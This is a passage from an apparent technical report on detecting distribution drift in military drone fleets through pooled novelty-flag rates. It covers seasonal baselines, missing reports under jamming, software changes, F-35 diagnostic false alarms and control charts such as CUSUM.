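| August | 0.425 | 0.427 |
| October | 0.425 | 0.351 |
| December | 0.422 | 0.174 |

December's result was less than half of August's, even with a model made for December. Winter light probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since the December model scored 0.422 on the date it was trained on. That date had snow on the ground, which may have made buildings stand out, but only half of the December images had snow. The model was trained on only one December, and conditions vary from one December to the next. The result also comes from only four December dates.

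For a fleet, this suggests defining strata by physical conditions, such as snow cover, where the log can record them. A stratum defined as "December" would mix snow-covered and bare ground, on which the model behaves differently.

Models also generalized poorly between seasons. For ten of the twelve months, the model chosen for that month performed best on its images. The December model had a median IoU of only 0.09 to 0.13 in almost every other month, while the February and March models usually stayed between 0.32 and 0.41 from February to October.

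IoU differed nearly as much between parts of the region as between August and December. Median IoU was 0.49 to 0.53 in industrial and densely built areas, and 0.28 to 0.34 in suburbs and villages, where many buildings are smaller than one pixel. A mission over villages would therefore look like a decline in the model's performance if the log recorded only "Warsaw".

#### One winter, two sites

The effect of a season can also depend on the place. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) tested a camera system that watches for drones. At each of two sites, they recorded in summer and winter from the same position with the same field of view. The table shows their results before they added simulated weather to the training data.

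| Site and season | mAP | Drones missed | False detections, as a share of all detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site, summer | 0.743 | 31.3% | 8.3% |
| First site, winter | 0.827 | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Second site, summer | 0.909 | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| Second site, winter | 0.749 | 2.5% | 5.4% |

Winter raised mAP at the first site and lowered it at the second. A regression with a single winter term would average the two effects and describe neither site well, so it needs an extra term for each combination of region and season. Whether winter made performance worse at the second site also depends on the measure, because the system missed fewer drones but gave more false detections and placed its boxes less accurately.

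Lenhard and colleagues also rendered the same simulated scenes in different weather, so that nothing else changed. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, while the share of false detections hardly changed. If a fleet's log has one entry per detected object, an object missed in fog leaves no entry and can't be flagged. The flag rate could then stay level or fall as the system misses more objects. A fleet can guard against this by counting whole images as inputs and also logging the number of detections per image.

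### Seasonal baselines from disease surveillance

Public health agencies have long had to decide whether a count is high for the time of year. A widely used method comes from the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues, who published it in 1996 for weekly infection reports in England and Wales. It compares the current week only with similar weeks in earlier years:

1. The software takes the same calendar week and the three weeks on either side of it from each of the past five years, which gives 35 past counts.
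2. It fits a regression to these counts, log μ_t = a + bt, where μ_t is the expected count in week t and b allows for a trend over the years. A dispersion factor φ allows the counts to vary more than independent events would.
3. It gives unusually high past counts less weight and fits the regression again, so that an old outbreak doesn't make a new one look normal.
4. It predicts the current count, μ₀, and sets an upper limit U above it. When the uncertainty in μ₀ is small, U = μ₀[1 + ⅔z√(φ/μ₀)]^(3/2), where z sets how rarely a normal week should exceed the limit.
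5. It reports an alarm if the current count is above U.

A fleet could apply this to weekly flags if the regression also included the number of inputs, N_t: log μ_t = log N_t + a + bt. Clinics serve a fairly steady population, but a fleet may process twice as many images one week as the next. If the expected count is 200 flags, φ is 3 and z is 2.58, the upper limit is about 266, so a week with 280 flags would cause an alarm.

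The US military has pooled weak local signals in this way. In 1999 the Department of Defense started ESSENCE, the Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-based Epidemics, in military clinics around Washington, and later extended it to bases around the world. The system groups the diagnosis codes from clinic visits into syndromes, such as respiratory or stomach illness, and flags days when a syndrome is more common than expected, allowing for patterns such as the day of the week. One soldier's cough is no cause for alarm, but an unusual number of coughs across several clinics might be the first sign of an epidemic. Civilian health departments later adopted the system.

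ESSENCE shows that armed forces can collect simple counts from scattered units and interpret them centrally, but not that novelty flags would be as informative. A clinic stays in one place and its patients change slowly, while a ship can move to new surroundings overnight. Doctors can also test patients to check whether an alert was real, but a fleet often has no equally quick way to check a model's answers.

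### Context-aware drift detection

Standardization and seasonal baselines adjust a rate. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) makes the same kind of adjustment in a test that compares whole batches. Its example is a camera that photographs different animals by day and by night. The test should raise an alarm for an owl in a daytime batch, but not for a night batch with only wolves and owls, even though the training data also contain daytime pictures.

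They call the permitted differences the context, C, which can be a time, a place, the weather or several such facts together. The monitored quantity, S, can be an input's features or its novelty score. Their test compares the distribution of S given C, for the contexts in the field batch, whereas an ordinary two-sample test compares the whole distribution of S.

The method comes from research on medical treatments, where doctors may give a drug mainly to sicker patients, so a fair comparison has to match patients who were equally sick. Here, coming from the field plays the part of the drug:

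1. Software sets aside some of the field batch's contexts, for example a quarter of them.
2. For each of these contexts, it computes an MMD in which inputs count more if their own context is similar. Coastal images are compared mostly with coastal images.
3. It averages the results. Because the contexts come from the field batch, the average gives most weight to conditions the fleet is meeting now.
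4. To get a p-value, it trains a classifier to estimate e(c), the probability that an input with context c came from the field. It then relabels every input at random, as "field" with probability e(c) and otherwise as "reference", and repeats steps 2 and 3. The p-value is the share of relabelings that give a larger average than the real one.

The last step preserves the mix of contexts. If nine tenths of the coastal images came from the field, a random relabeling also marks about nine tenths of them as field images. An ordinary shuffle would spread the coastal images evenly, and the real field batch would look unusual just because it contains so many of them.

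When the statistic is applied to flags instead of features, using the simplest similarity measure, it equals the squared difference in flag rate within each context, averaged over the mix of contexts in the field. For the desert and coastal fleet, its true value is zero in April and above zero in May, which is correct in both months.

Cobb and Van Looveren first tried the method on artificial data in which S depended on C. When they narrowed the range of contexts slightly, the ordinary two-sample tests gave false alarms far more often than the chosen rate. The context-aware test kept to that rate. A simpler method, which samples reference data to match the field's contexts and then runs an ordinary MMD test, nearly did too. But it was worse at detecting real changes, especially when the field data formed two separate groups of contexts and only one had changed. In that case it compared inputs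 across the two groups as well as within them, which added noise.

In another experiment, the data came from two hidden subpopulations, and the software had to infer which one each input belonged to. Unlike the simpler method, the context-aware test again kept its false-alarm rate when the sizes of the subpopulations changed.

Another experiment used photographs in six broad classes, with the classifier's own predictions as the context. Batches containing only some of the six classes caused no excess false alarms. The context-aware test detected real changes in the content of one or two classes more reliably than ordinary MMD, and the two tests did equally well when three or more classes changed. The experiments show that the method works when the recorded context is the right one, but they used no fleet data or overhead imagery.

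The method requires e(c) to be below 1 wherever the fleet operates. If a ship enters a kind of water that the reference sample doesn't cover, every input with that context comes from the field, and every relabeling still assigns it to the field, so the software has nothing to compare it with. Any adjustment has this limit, but the condition makes it explicit. A fleet should report such inputs as "no reference data" instead of letting them pass as normal.

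### When adjustment hides harm

All of these methods treat some variation as normal. Critics object that normal conditions can still be dangerous. Suppose a model's flag rate rises every winter from 3% to 6%, and its error rate rises from 5% to 12%, past an agreed limit of 8%. With a seasonal baseline, a 6% flag rate is normal for winter, so the rise that would have warned the crews triggers no alarm.

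The Warsaw results show how correcting for season can hide a real problem. An analyst who compared each December only with earlier Decembers would come to expect poor building maps and see nothing wrong with them. The trend term in Farrington's regression can also hide a slow decline in performance, because a flag rate that climbs steadily for five years becomes the expected rate. In the multilevel regression, the unit term can absorb the effect of a scratched lens if the camera has had the scratch from the start.

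The choice of context in Cobb and Van Looveren's test can also hide harm. In the earlier example, where the enemy leaves only trucks in the field, the model's error rate triples, but each truck still looks like the trucks in the training data. A test that uses the predicted class as context would therefore raise no alarm, as intended.

Supporters of adjustment reply that an alarm that goes off every December is also of little use. Leest and colleagues list alert fatigue among the main problems practitioners report, and note that poorly calibrated thresholds and two-sample tests cause too many alerts. Crews who expect the winter alarm will learn to ignore it, and will then also ignore a January alarm raised because the enemy has changed its camouflage. If winter harms the model's performance, testing should have revealed that before the first winter, and the stated limits on the model's use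 should include it.

Each side is right about a different question. To judge whether something is unexpected, it is essential to adjust for place, season and type of mission by comparing it with what the fleet normally sees in the same circumstances. Judging whether the model is outside its tested conditions requires a comparison with its test records. An adjusted flag rate can't show this, because a condition can recur every year without anyone having tested the model in it. Lenhard and colleagues use the engineering term operational design domain for the range of conditions in which a system must work reliably.

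| | Flag rate normal for the place, season and mission | Flag rate higher than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Model passed tests in these conditions | No sign of a problem | Something has changed, so look for the cause |
| Model failed or never had tests in these conditions | No alarm, but good performance is unproven | Both problems at once |

Adjustment hides the case in the lower left cell. A fleet can fill in the rows from the drift log without any statistics, by counting the inputs that come from strata in which the model has passed a test. If their share falls from 95% to 60% in November, the commander should know, regardless of the flag rate.

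It makes sense to adjust only for conditions in which the model has been tested and has done acceptably. If it has done so in both desert and coast, they can go into the reference shares, because a change in the mix is then harmless. An untested winter should be reported separately, with its unadjusted flag rate. Tested strata still need an occasional audit of their error rates.

### New theaters and new models

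The methods above need a record of normal flag rates, and a fleet lacks one when it most needs it. A force that enters a new theater has no flag rates from there. A model that went into service in April has none from winter, so nobody can tell whether December's flags come from the season or from something else that began in December. A regression can't separate the two either, because its season and week terms change together. Farrington's method needs five years of counts, and few models will stay in service unchanged for that long. An update can change the flag rate on identical inputs, so the old baseline may not apply to the new version.

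Collecting more images can't fully make up for having few years of data. If the fleet's winter flag rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one point, then even with unlimited images from a single winter, the next winter's rate could differ by up to about 2.8 points in either direction at 95% confidence. After five winters, the margin around the five-winter average would be about 2.1 points. Both figures assume that the analyst knows the yearly standard deviation, which can't be estimated from a single winter.

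To fill in part of the missing record, engineers can run the current model and detector on raw images from earlier years and see what the flag rates would have been. This works only if the fleet kept a random sample of those images, not just the flagged ones. For overhead imagery of a new theater, free satellite archives may help, but they have gaps where the weather is bad. After Romaszewski and colleagues excluded cloudy images, their seven years of data contained nine dates in March and only two in January. Satellite sensors also differ from drone cameras, so flag rates from satellite images would need a correction.

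When a new software version replaces an old one, engineers can run both on the same inputs for a few weeks. If the old version flags 4% of them and the new one 6%, the difference comes from the software, and analysts can use it to link the two versions' records. The link may not hold in other seasons, because the versions could differ more over snow than over grass.

Before operations begin in a new theater, reconnaissance flights could collect images in each main type of terrain, and reviewers could label a random sample. This would answer both questions in the table by showing the normal flag rate and the error rate. As in the audit, each stratum would need about 1,800 independent images. Until then, the multilevel regression can provide an estimate based on similar regions, with a wide margin of error.

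Simulation can supply images of seasons in which the fleet hasn't operated. Lenhard and colleagues produced 55,187 images by rendering the same city scenes in different seasons and weather, with the drone in the same position each time. Engineers could run a novelty detector on the same scenes with and without snow to measure the effect of snow alone on the flag rate. But a detector may also flag an image because it is artificial, so the difference between the two flag rates is a safer guide than either rate.

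Unlabeled images from the theater can at least show where it resembles the training data. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024), Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues use a trained model's internal features to sort such images into provisional "familiar" and "novel" groups, then train a small classifier to tell the groups apart. The provisional sorting was close to the best achievable in 13 of 17 tests on satellite images. Planners could use a map of the results to decide where to send the first labeled survey flights, although a familiar appearance wouldn't prove that the model works there.

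## Missing reports, changed settings and enemy interference

An analyst can adjust for place, season and mission only in the reports that arrive, and only while a flag keeps the same meaning. Either condition can fail in a war, because jamming stops some units from reporting, engineers change thresholds and software, and an enemy may try to raise the flag rate or hold it down.

### When the units with the most flags can't report

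Take a fleet of 100 equally active units that normally flag 3% of their inputs. Conditions change in an area where 20 of them work, and those 20 start to flag 20%. The enemy is also jamming radio links there, so only five of the 20 can report.

| | Units | Flag rate | Units that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the jammed area | 80 | 3% | 80 |
| Inside the jammed area | 20 | 20% | 5 |
| Whole fleet | 100 | 6.4% | 85 |

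The fleet's true rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 20% = 6.4%. The rate among the units that report is (80 × 3% + 5 × 20%)/85 = 4.0%, so the analyst sees less than a third of the rise. If all 20 affected units stopped reporting, the observed rate would be 3%, the same as with no shift. More inputs per unit wouldn't help, because the error comes from which units are missing. A storm can cause this without any enemy action, by clouding the water and breaking the satellite link on the same day.

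If the log or the mission orders record where each unit was, standardization can weight the five reporting units to represent all 20, which gives the correct 6.4%. This works only if the five resemble the other 15. Units that get a message through may be at the edge of the jammed area, where conditions have changed less. If they flag 10% and the silent units flag about 23%, the area still averages 20%, but the standardized estimate is 4.4% instead of 6.4%.

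### Bounds for the missing units

An analyst who doesn't want to guess can work out the lowest and highest rates that fit the reports. If a share m of all inputs is missing and the observed rate is r_obs, the true rate lies between

(1 − m) × r_obs and (1 − m) × r_obs + m.

Economists call these Manski bounds. The lower bound assumes the missing units flagged nothing, and the upper bound assumes they flagged everything. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range.

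| Assumption about the 15 silent units | Flag rate of the whole fleet |
|---|---|
| They flag anywhere from 0% to 100% | 3.4% to 18.4% |
| They flag from 3% to 20%, the range among reporting units | 3.9% to 6.4% |
| They flag as often as the reporting units in their area | 6.4% |

The range in the first row is wide but still informative. Even if the silent units flagged nothing, the rate would be 0.4 points above the usual 3%. With 100 inputs per unit, that excess is a little over two standard errors.

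The analyst can also calculate how high the silent units' flag rate would have to be to change a decision. If a commander would act at a pooled rate of 5%, the silent units' rate would have to exceed about 10.7%. That seems likely, since the rate in neighboring units is 20%.

The worst-case range is as wide as the missing share, here 15 percentage points, no matter how many inputs the other units send. To calculate the range, the analyst also needs the number of inputs that the silent units processed, and may have to estimate it from mission plans.

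### Silence as a signal

The missing reports are also evidence. Suppose each unit has a 2% chance of failing to report in an ordinary week, independently of the others. On average, two units in the fleet would be silent each week, and six or more would be silent in only about 1.5% of weeks. Fifteen would almost never be silent by chance, especially in one area. An alarm set at six silent units would catch the jamming even if the flag rate hardly changed.

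An alarm about missing reports doesn't identify the cause. A submarine drone may be under orders to stay silent, or a server ashore may have failed, so the log needs to list the reports that were due. A unit that processed nothing should still send a report of zero, and reports should be numbered so that gaps are visible. If every report also includes running totals since launch, one report received after jamming ends is enough to recover the missed counts, but not the dates they belong to.

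Long gaps in reporting are realistic. The F-35 fighter relies on a logistics network called ALIS for maintenance and planning. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, cited the program office's view in its fiscal 2017 report that the aircraft could operate for up to 30 days without a connection to ALIS. It called for tests of long disconnections. DOT&E (2024) describes a limited test in August 2023, where a unit flew and maintained F-35As with its squadron equipment offline, and recommends further tests under other degraded conditions.

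### Late uploads and the most recent weeks

Late reports distort the newest figures most. Suppose that of the 20 units in the jammed area, five upload immediately, ten upload a week late and five upload two weeks late. Suppose also that conditions changed a month ago and have been steady since.

| Week of the inputs | Units heard from so far | Flag rate shown today |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks ago | 100 | 6.4% |
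| Last week | 95 | 5.7% |
| This week | 85 | 4.0% |

The shift appears to be fading, although every week's figure will eventually reach 6.4%. A simple safeguard is to compare weeks at the same age, for example this week's first figure with the first figures of earlier weeks.

Epidemiologists go further and estimate the final count from past delays, a method they call nowcasting. If a quarter of the jammed area's inputs usually arrive in the first week, an analyst can multiply that area's inputs and flags by four, which again gives 6.4%. The estimate will be too low if the jamming has got worse and less than a quarter has arrived. Early rates can also be too high, because a vehicle with a poor link may send its flags before its input totals.

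Human review adds further delay. DOT&E's 2024 assessment had aircraft availability figures up to the end of fiscal 2023, but reliability figures only up to fiscal 2022, because government and contractor teams first had to review the maintenance records.

### New thresholds, new software and worn sensors

Changes on board a unit can alter the flag rate even when every report arrives on time. If engineers lower the threshold from the 98th to the 95th percentile of familiar scores, the false-flag rate rises from 2% to 5%. New software can change the scores themselves. Hao and colleagues point out that compressing a model to fit a phone can make it worse at particular classes, so two devices with the same trained model may behave differently. The version field should therefore identify the exact compressed copy as well as the model.

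Crews tired of flags may switch the detector off. If the 20 units in the example did that and the log recorded their inputs as unflagged, the fleet's recorded rate would be 80 × 3%/100 = 2.4%, which is below its normal level even though the true rate had doubled. The log needs a separate code for "detector off" so that analysts can treat those inputs as missing and compute bounds for them.

Version fields show when something changed, but not how much the change affected the flag rate. To keep threshold changes from affecting the fleet's count, the software can apply a second, fixed threshold to the same scores and count those flags, while crews still see flags from the adjustable threshold. A new detector may score on a different scale, which would make the fixed threshold meaningless.

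Replaying stored inputs through both software versions shows how much the update itself changes the flag rate. Running the versions side by side would show this too, but replay can also compare inputs from different months. In this invented example, a fleet flagged 3.0% of inputs as novel in January with its old software and 5.6% in June with its new software. Engineers kept random samples of inputs from both months and ran both versions on both samples.

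| | January inputs | June inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| New software | 4.5% | 5.6% |

The change in inputs accounts for 0.9 or 1.1 points of the logged rise, depending on which software version is held fixed, and the software update accounts for 1.5 or 1.7, depending on which month's inputs are used. The split isn't exact because the month and the version interact slightly, but more than half of the rise came from the update.

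Replaying stored pictures through both software versions can't distinguish a worn sensor from a changed theater, because the effects of a scratched lens, for example, are already in the pictures. To tell the two apart, crews can photograph a fixed test target before each mission or send a unit with a fresh sensor through the same water.

| Cause of extra flags | January inputs replayed through current software | Pictures of a test target | Unit with the same software and a fresh sensor |
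|---|---|---|---|
| New software or threshold | More flags | Higher scores likely | More flags |
| Worn sensor | No change | Higher scores likely | No change |
| Changed conditions | No change | No change | More flags |

Moving a vehicle also helps distinguish lens wear from murky water, because flags caused by wear continue after the vehicle leaves the murky area. But if many vehicles entered service together, their lenses may age together, and the fleet's flag rate will rise slowly as if the theater were changing.

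### False alarms in the F-35's diagnostics

The F-35 is a good precedent for an alert rate that depends heavily on the detector. Its diagnostic system sends a code when it detects a fault on the aircraft. Like novelty flags, these codes are automatic alerts pooled across a fleet, though they report faults rather than unfamiliar images. Mechanics can check whether the codes were right. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2017 gives preliminary figures for aircraft with two generations of software, covering the three months to February 2017.

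| | Block 2B | Block 3F | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hours between false alarms | 0.71 | 1.03 | 50 |
| False alarms per valid maintenance event | 14 | 33 | None |
| Flight hours in the data | 2,634 | 430 | None |

Only one alert in 34 was valid on Block 3F aircraft, compared with one in 15 on Block 2B. If each valid event came from one alert, Block 3F aircraft produced about 1.0 alerts an hour and Block 2B about 1.5, so someone who saw only those totals might conclude that the newer aircraft were healthier. The Block 3F ratio is uncertain because it rests on only about 13 valid events, inferred from 430 hours. DOT&E also warns that false alarms on those aircraft may be underreported, since staff in a test control room could tell the pilot that an alert was false. A fleet that counted novelty flags would have only the totals, unless it audited its inputs.

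In 2016, F-35 maintenance supervisors could cancel a code they knew to be false without opening a work order, and the program didn't count these canceled codes as false alarms. By 2017, engineers were testing a filter to suppress false alarms, which would lower the alert rate without any change to the aircraft. DOT&E expected some improvement, but not enough to meet the requirement.

The problem lasted. According to The Spokesman-Review, DOT&E's main F-35 report of February 2024 put the rate at one false alarm per hour, still against a requirement of one per 50 hours. That rate may describe an older fleet than the date suggests, because the reliability data from those tests end in September 2019. POGO, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the report. Its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* quotes the explanation that new software loads and hardware versions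 tend to produce new false alarms, and that the filters lag behind. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E counted six software versions supporting 430 delivered aircraft, so a single alert rate for that fleet would have mixed all six.

A new definition can change a fleet statistic just as much. In 2017 the program office began reporting a second version of its critical-failure figure, which excluded failures that took less than eight hours to fix. In this version, the F-35A's average time between critical failures was 27.4 flight hours instead of 7.7. DOT&E objected that the rule ignored about three quarters of critical failures. Defense-Aerospace's *F-35 Program Massages Flight Test Results* describes a 2013 case in which the program office reclassified every broken nut-plate, a threaded anchor for access panels, as handling damage instead of a design fault. The design-reliability figure rose at once, with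 no change to the aircraft. Redefining what counts as an input or a flag could distort a drift log in the same way.

### An enemy who wants to move the rate

DIU lists adversarial activity among the reasons the Pentagon needs to redeploy models quickly. An enemy who knows that a fleet counts flags could try to raise or lower the count.

Enemy decoys can raise the fleet's flag rate. If a fleet processes 10,000 inputs and flags 3%, decoys that draw a flag in 200 of them lift the rate to about 4.9%. The enemy may hope that commanders will withdraw a model that works, or that crews will get used to ignoring flags. Analysts can use the pooled log to see whether the new flags cluster around a few places and dates, and stored images may show the same object repeatedly. They can't infer intent from this pattern, because a harmless new kind of fishing buoy would produce it too. If the decoys stay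 out for months and analysts accept 4.9% as normal, they will have to detect any later rise against that higher baseline.

Disguise is harder to counter, because vehicles that look familiar don't raise extra flags, however many inputs the fleet pools. Other records may still reveal them, for example if radar readings don't match the camera images. Otherwise, the fleet depends on its random audits to find them.

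An enemy can also choose which reports go missing by jamming only the places where it has changed something. The analyst then has no good reason to assume that silent units resemble the ones that report, so only the worst-case bounds are safe.

False reports can also distort the pooled rate. If 100 units each flag 6% of 100 inputs, but one is captured and instead reports 10,000 inputs and no flags, the pooled rate falls to about 3%. Digital signatures keep outsiders from sending reports, but a captured unit may still hold its signing keys. Checking each unit's reported inputs against its planned activity would expose such a large exaggeration.

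One false report also has little effect on the median of the units' individual flag rates. But in the jammed fleet at the start of this section, the median would be 3% even if every unit reported, because 80 of the 100 units flag 3%. Analysts who relied on the median alone would miss a real change that affected a fifth of the units, so they should also check the pooled rate and the rates for each area.

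## Detecting a rising rate without constant false alarms

A fleet's flag rate moves a little every day even when conditions hold steady, so analysts need to decide how large a rise should trigger an alarm. If the threshold is too high, a real shift can go unnoticed for weeks, but if it is too low, crews get so many false alarms that they stop reading them. Factories adopted control charts a century ago to make the same choice about the share of defective parts, and many still use them.

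### A control chart for the flag rate

A control chart plots a rate over time against a limit that chance alone should rarely cross. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the idea to Walter Shewhart's work on industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Shewhart's chart raises an alarm the first time a value falls outside its limits and does not use earlier values.

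Suppose a fleet has 200 units, each processing 500 inputs a day, and normally flags 3% of them. (The 3% stands for the expected rate after any adjustment for place, season and mission.) For N = 100,000 inputs a day, the usual upper limit is three standard errors above the expected rate p:

p + 3√(p(1 − p)/N) = 3% + 3 × 0.054 points = 3.16%.

If the inputs were independent, chance would push the rate over this limit on about one day in 741, or once in two years.

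### Why successive frames widen the limit

The inputs aren't independent. A drone that films one odd-looking boat for ten seconds at 30 frames per second can add 300 flags to the log.

To allow for this, let ρ be the correlation between the flags on any two inputs from the same unit on the same day. Each flag, counted as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). A unit's total over m inputs has m of these variances plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of inputs:

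variance of the total = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The bracketed term, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. With m = 500 and ρ = 0.02, it is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. The standard error grows by a factor of √10.98, or about 3.3, from 0.054 to 0.179 points, and the limit rises from 3.16% to 3.54%. An analyst who kept the old limit would get a false alarm on about 18% of days, or more than once a week.

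Even a correlation as small as 0.02 means that the units' underlying rates on a given day vary around an average of 3% with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. This variation includes only departures from each unit's own expected rate.

The 100,000 inputs carry about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. (DataEval's cap, which counts a batch as at most 75 inputs, is a much cruder correction.) Doubling the frames recorded per unit to 1,000 lowers the limit only from 3.54% to 3.52%, while doubling the number of units lowers it to 3.38%. Uneven activity raises the limit. If half the units process 900 inputs each and the other half 100 each, the total is still 100,000, but the design effect rises to about 17 and the limit to 3.67%.

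Correlation also weakens the statistical case for pooling. With 200 vehicles and 50 inputs each, a rise in the flag rate from 5% to 7% is about nine standard errors if the inputs are independent, but about 6.5 if ρ = 0.02. The rise is still obvious, but correlation would reduce that number far more in a fleet that logs every video frame.

### Charts corrected for overdispersion

An analyst can estimate ρ from quiet days in the drift log. The daily flag rates of units with 500 inputs a day would have a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points from chance alone. If the observed standard deviation is 2.5 points, ρ is about 0.02.

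The design effect still leaves out variation that affects all the units at once, which adding units doesn't reduce. If haze over the whole theater makes the fleet's true rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the total standard error is √(0.179² + 0.2²) = 0.27 points and the limit becomes 3.8%.

The statistician David Laney proposed a chart in 2002 that corrects for both kinds of overdispersion without a model of either:

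1. For each quiet day, the software divides the rate's distance from 3% by the ordinary standard error, 0.054 points, to get a score z.
2. It averages the absolute differences between each day's z and the next day's.
3. It divides that average by 1.128, the value that independent inputs would give on average.
4. It multiplies the distance between the 3% line and the limit by the result.

For this fleet, the multiplier is about 3.3 without the haze and 5.0 with it. The method relies on differences between neighboring days, so it underestimates variation that comes and goes over weeks. If two weeks of haze are followed by two weeks of clear weather, most neighboring days look alike, and the limit is too tight. Using the standard deviation over the whole reference period would avoid this, but an undetected shift in that period would then widen the limit and make the next shift harder to detect.

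A fleet could also set the alarm limit by repeated trials on its own records. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, did this for batch tests. They split each source dataset at random 100 times, ran the test on every split, and used the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the alarm level. They wanted to avoid the Bonferroni correction, which is too strict when tests overlap. With two classes, for instance, the tests on the two class probabilities are the same test, so the correction halves the false-alarm rate for no benefit. A fleet using this method would have to draw whole unit-days at random, because splitting by frame would put near-identical pictures on both sides and make the limit far too tight.

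### The cumulative-sum chart

Shewhart's chart is slow to detect small changes because it forgets yesterday's result. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time. To watch for a rise from 3% to 4%, the software does the following:

1. It starts the sum at zero.
2. For each flag, it adds ln(0.04/0.03) = ln(4/3), or 0.288.
3. For each unflagged input, it adds ln(0.96/0.97), or −0.0104.
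4. If the sum falls below zero, it restarts at zero.
5. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold b.

Each step is the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability at a 4% rate and its probability at a 3% rate. The sum changes by −0.14 over a hundred inputs with three flags and by +0.16 over a hundred with four. On average, it falls by 0.00142 per input at 3% and rises by 0.00156 per input at 4%. The average rise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two rates, which measures the average evidence per input.

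Restarting the sum at zero prevents a long delay in detection. Without the restart, a million inputs at 3% would take the sum down to about −1,420, and the fleet would need some 910,000 inputs at the new rate, or nine days, just to get back to zero.

For independent inputs, Halme and Koivunen explain that the average number of inputs before a false alarm is at least eᵇ, and the detection delay is roughly b divided by the KL divergence. Raising b therefore gives better protection against false alarms but slows detection.

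| Average interval between false alarms, at least | Threshold b | Delay in detecting 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million inputs (10 days) | 13.8 | 8,900 inputs (2.1 hours) |
| 36.5 million inputs (1 year) | 17.4 | 11,200 inputs (2.7 hours) |
| 365 million inputs (10 years) | 19.7 | 12,600 inputs (3.0 hours) |

Multiplying the interval between false alarms by ten adds only about 1,500 inputs to the detection delay. No method with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM when both rates are known and the inputs are independent.

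The table would be badly wrong for raw video. With b = 17.4, a run of 61 flagged frames raises an alarm, and a drone filming one strange boat produces that many in about two seconds. A rough fix is to update the sum once a day and divide the day's change by the design effect. An average day at 3% then changes the sum by −12.9, and an average day at 4% changes it by +14.2. A threshold of ln 365, or 5.9, limits false alarms to at most about one a year, and the chart would then catch the rise on the first day about 93% of the time. This alarm is more trustworthy, but it comes at the end of the day instead of after three hours.

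The same kind of running score works on predicted classes, and each vehicle could send its class counts along with its binned scores. Mejia and Gornet, in *Detecting shifts in your data*, describe one from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that US intelligence agencies fund. The score grows as the shares of predicted classes move away from the expected shares. They tested it by removing some of the zeros from a public set of handwritten digits, and they describe it as far from the state of the art.

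### Exponentially weighted averages

A third chart uses a moving average of the flag rate, the same kind of average that Sethi and Kantardzic use for their count of uncertain inputs. For example, today's flag rate could have a weight of 0.2 and yesterday's average a weight of 0.8. With these weights, averaging cuts the standard error to √(0.2/1.8), or one third, of its daily value, so the three-standard-error limit falls from 3.54% to 3.18%. The table gives the average number of days each chart needs to detect a fleet-wide rise, using standard approximations and a design effect of 11. The CUSUM is tuned to detect a rise to 3.2%, and each chart would give a false alarm about once every two or three years.

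| New flag rate | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 29 days | 8 days | 9 days |
| 3.5% | 2.4 days | 2.4 days | 2.6 days |
| 4.0% | 1.0 day | 1.3 days | 1.3 days |

The Shewhart chart detects a rise of half a point or more as well as the other methods do, but it is far worse at detecting a small one. CUSUM and the weighted average perform nearly equally well, and the average is easier to explain to a commander because it is still a flag rate. A fleet could reasonably plot the average and keep the daily limit to catch sudden jumps.

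All of these charts treat each extra day of delay as equally harmful. In war, later days might do more harm, for example if an enemy uses the time to spread a disguise that works. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM for harm that grows exponentially with delay. It adds a small constant to the sum at every step, which triggers the alarm sooner.

### One pooled chart or many local ones

A pooled chart dilutes a change that affects only a few units, while 200 separate charts create 200 opportunities a day for a false alarm. With limits set at three standard errors, the separate charts would together produce a false alarm about every four days if their rates followed a bell curve. False alarms would actually be more frequent, because most units flag almost nothing on a given day and a few flag a great deal.

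Suppose the 200 units work in 20 areas, ten to an area, and analysts set each system of charts to give about one false alarm a year. The calculation below tests each system against three shifts. It assumes the units' underlying daily rates follow a beta distribution, a standard skewed curve for proportions, with ρ = 0.02. Each chart uses one day's data at a time, and the last three columns give the average delay in days.

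| Charts | Alarm limit | Whole fleet rises to 4% | Ten units in one area rise to 10% | Ten scattered units rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled chart | 3.5% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 unit charts | 24% | About 110 | 18 | 18 |
| 20 area charts | 6.7% | 11 | 1 | About 50 |
| Pooled and area charts together | 3.6% and 7.0% | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The unit charts perform badly in every row. A single unit's rate varies so much that its limit has to be 24% to keep false alarms rare, and even a unit whose true average has tripled rarely reaches it. When ten units in one area change, the fleet's rate rises to only 3.35%, which is below the pooled limit, so the pooled chart signals only on a day when chance pushes the rate over the limit. The area's own rate is 10%, far above its limit. CUSUMs would shorten the longer delays in every row by carrying evidence over from day to day.

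Running the pooled and area charts together barely slows detection. Each set is allowed half of the total false alarms, which raises the limits slightly, but the combination still detects both the fleet-wide and the local shift on the first day. It delays detection by two days when the shift affects scattered units, where the area charts contribute little.

This favors counting flags, as long as the log records each unit's counts and position. The simplest version, a single count for the whole fleet, would not reveal a bay full of novel objects for most of a week.

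### Looking for an unknown group of units

The area charts did well because the affected units happened to fill one area. If the same ten units were split evenly between two areas, the delay would still be only about a day and a half, but if they were split evenly among four, it would be eight or nine days.

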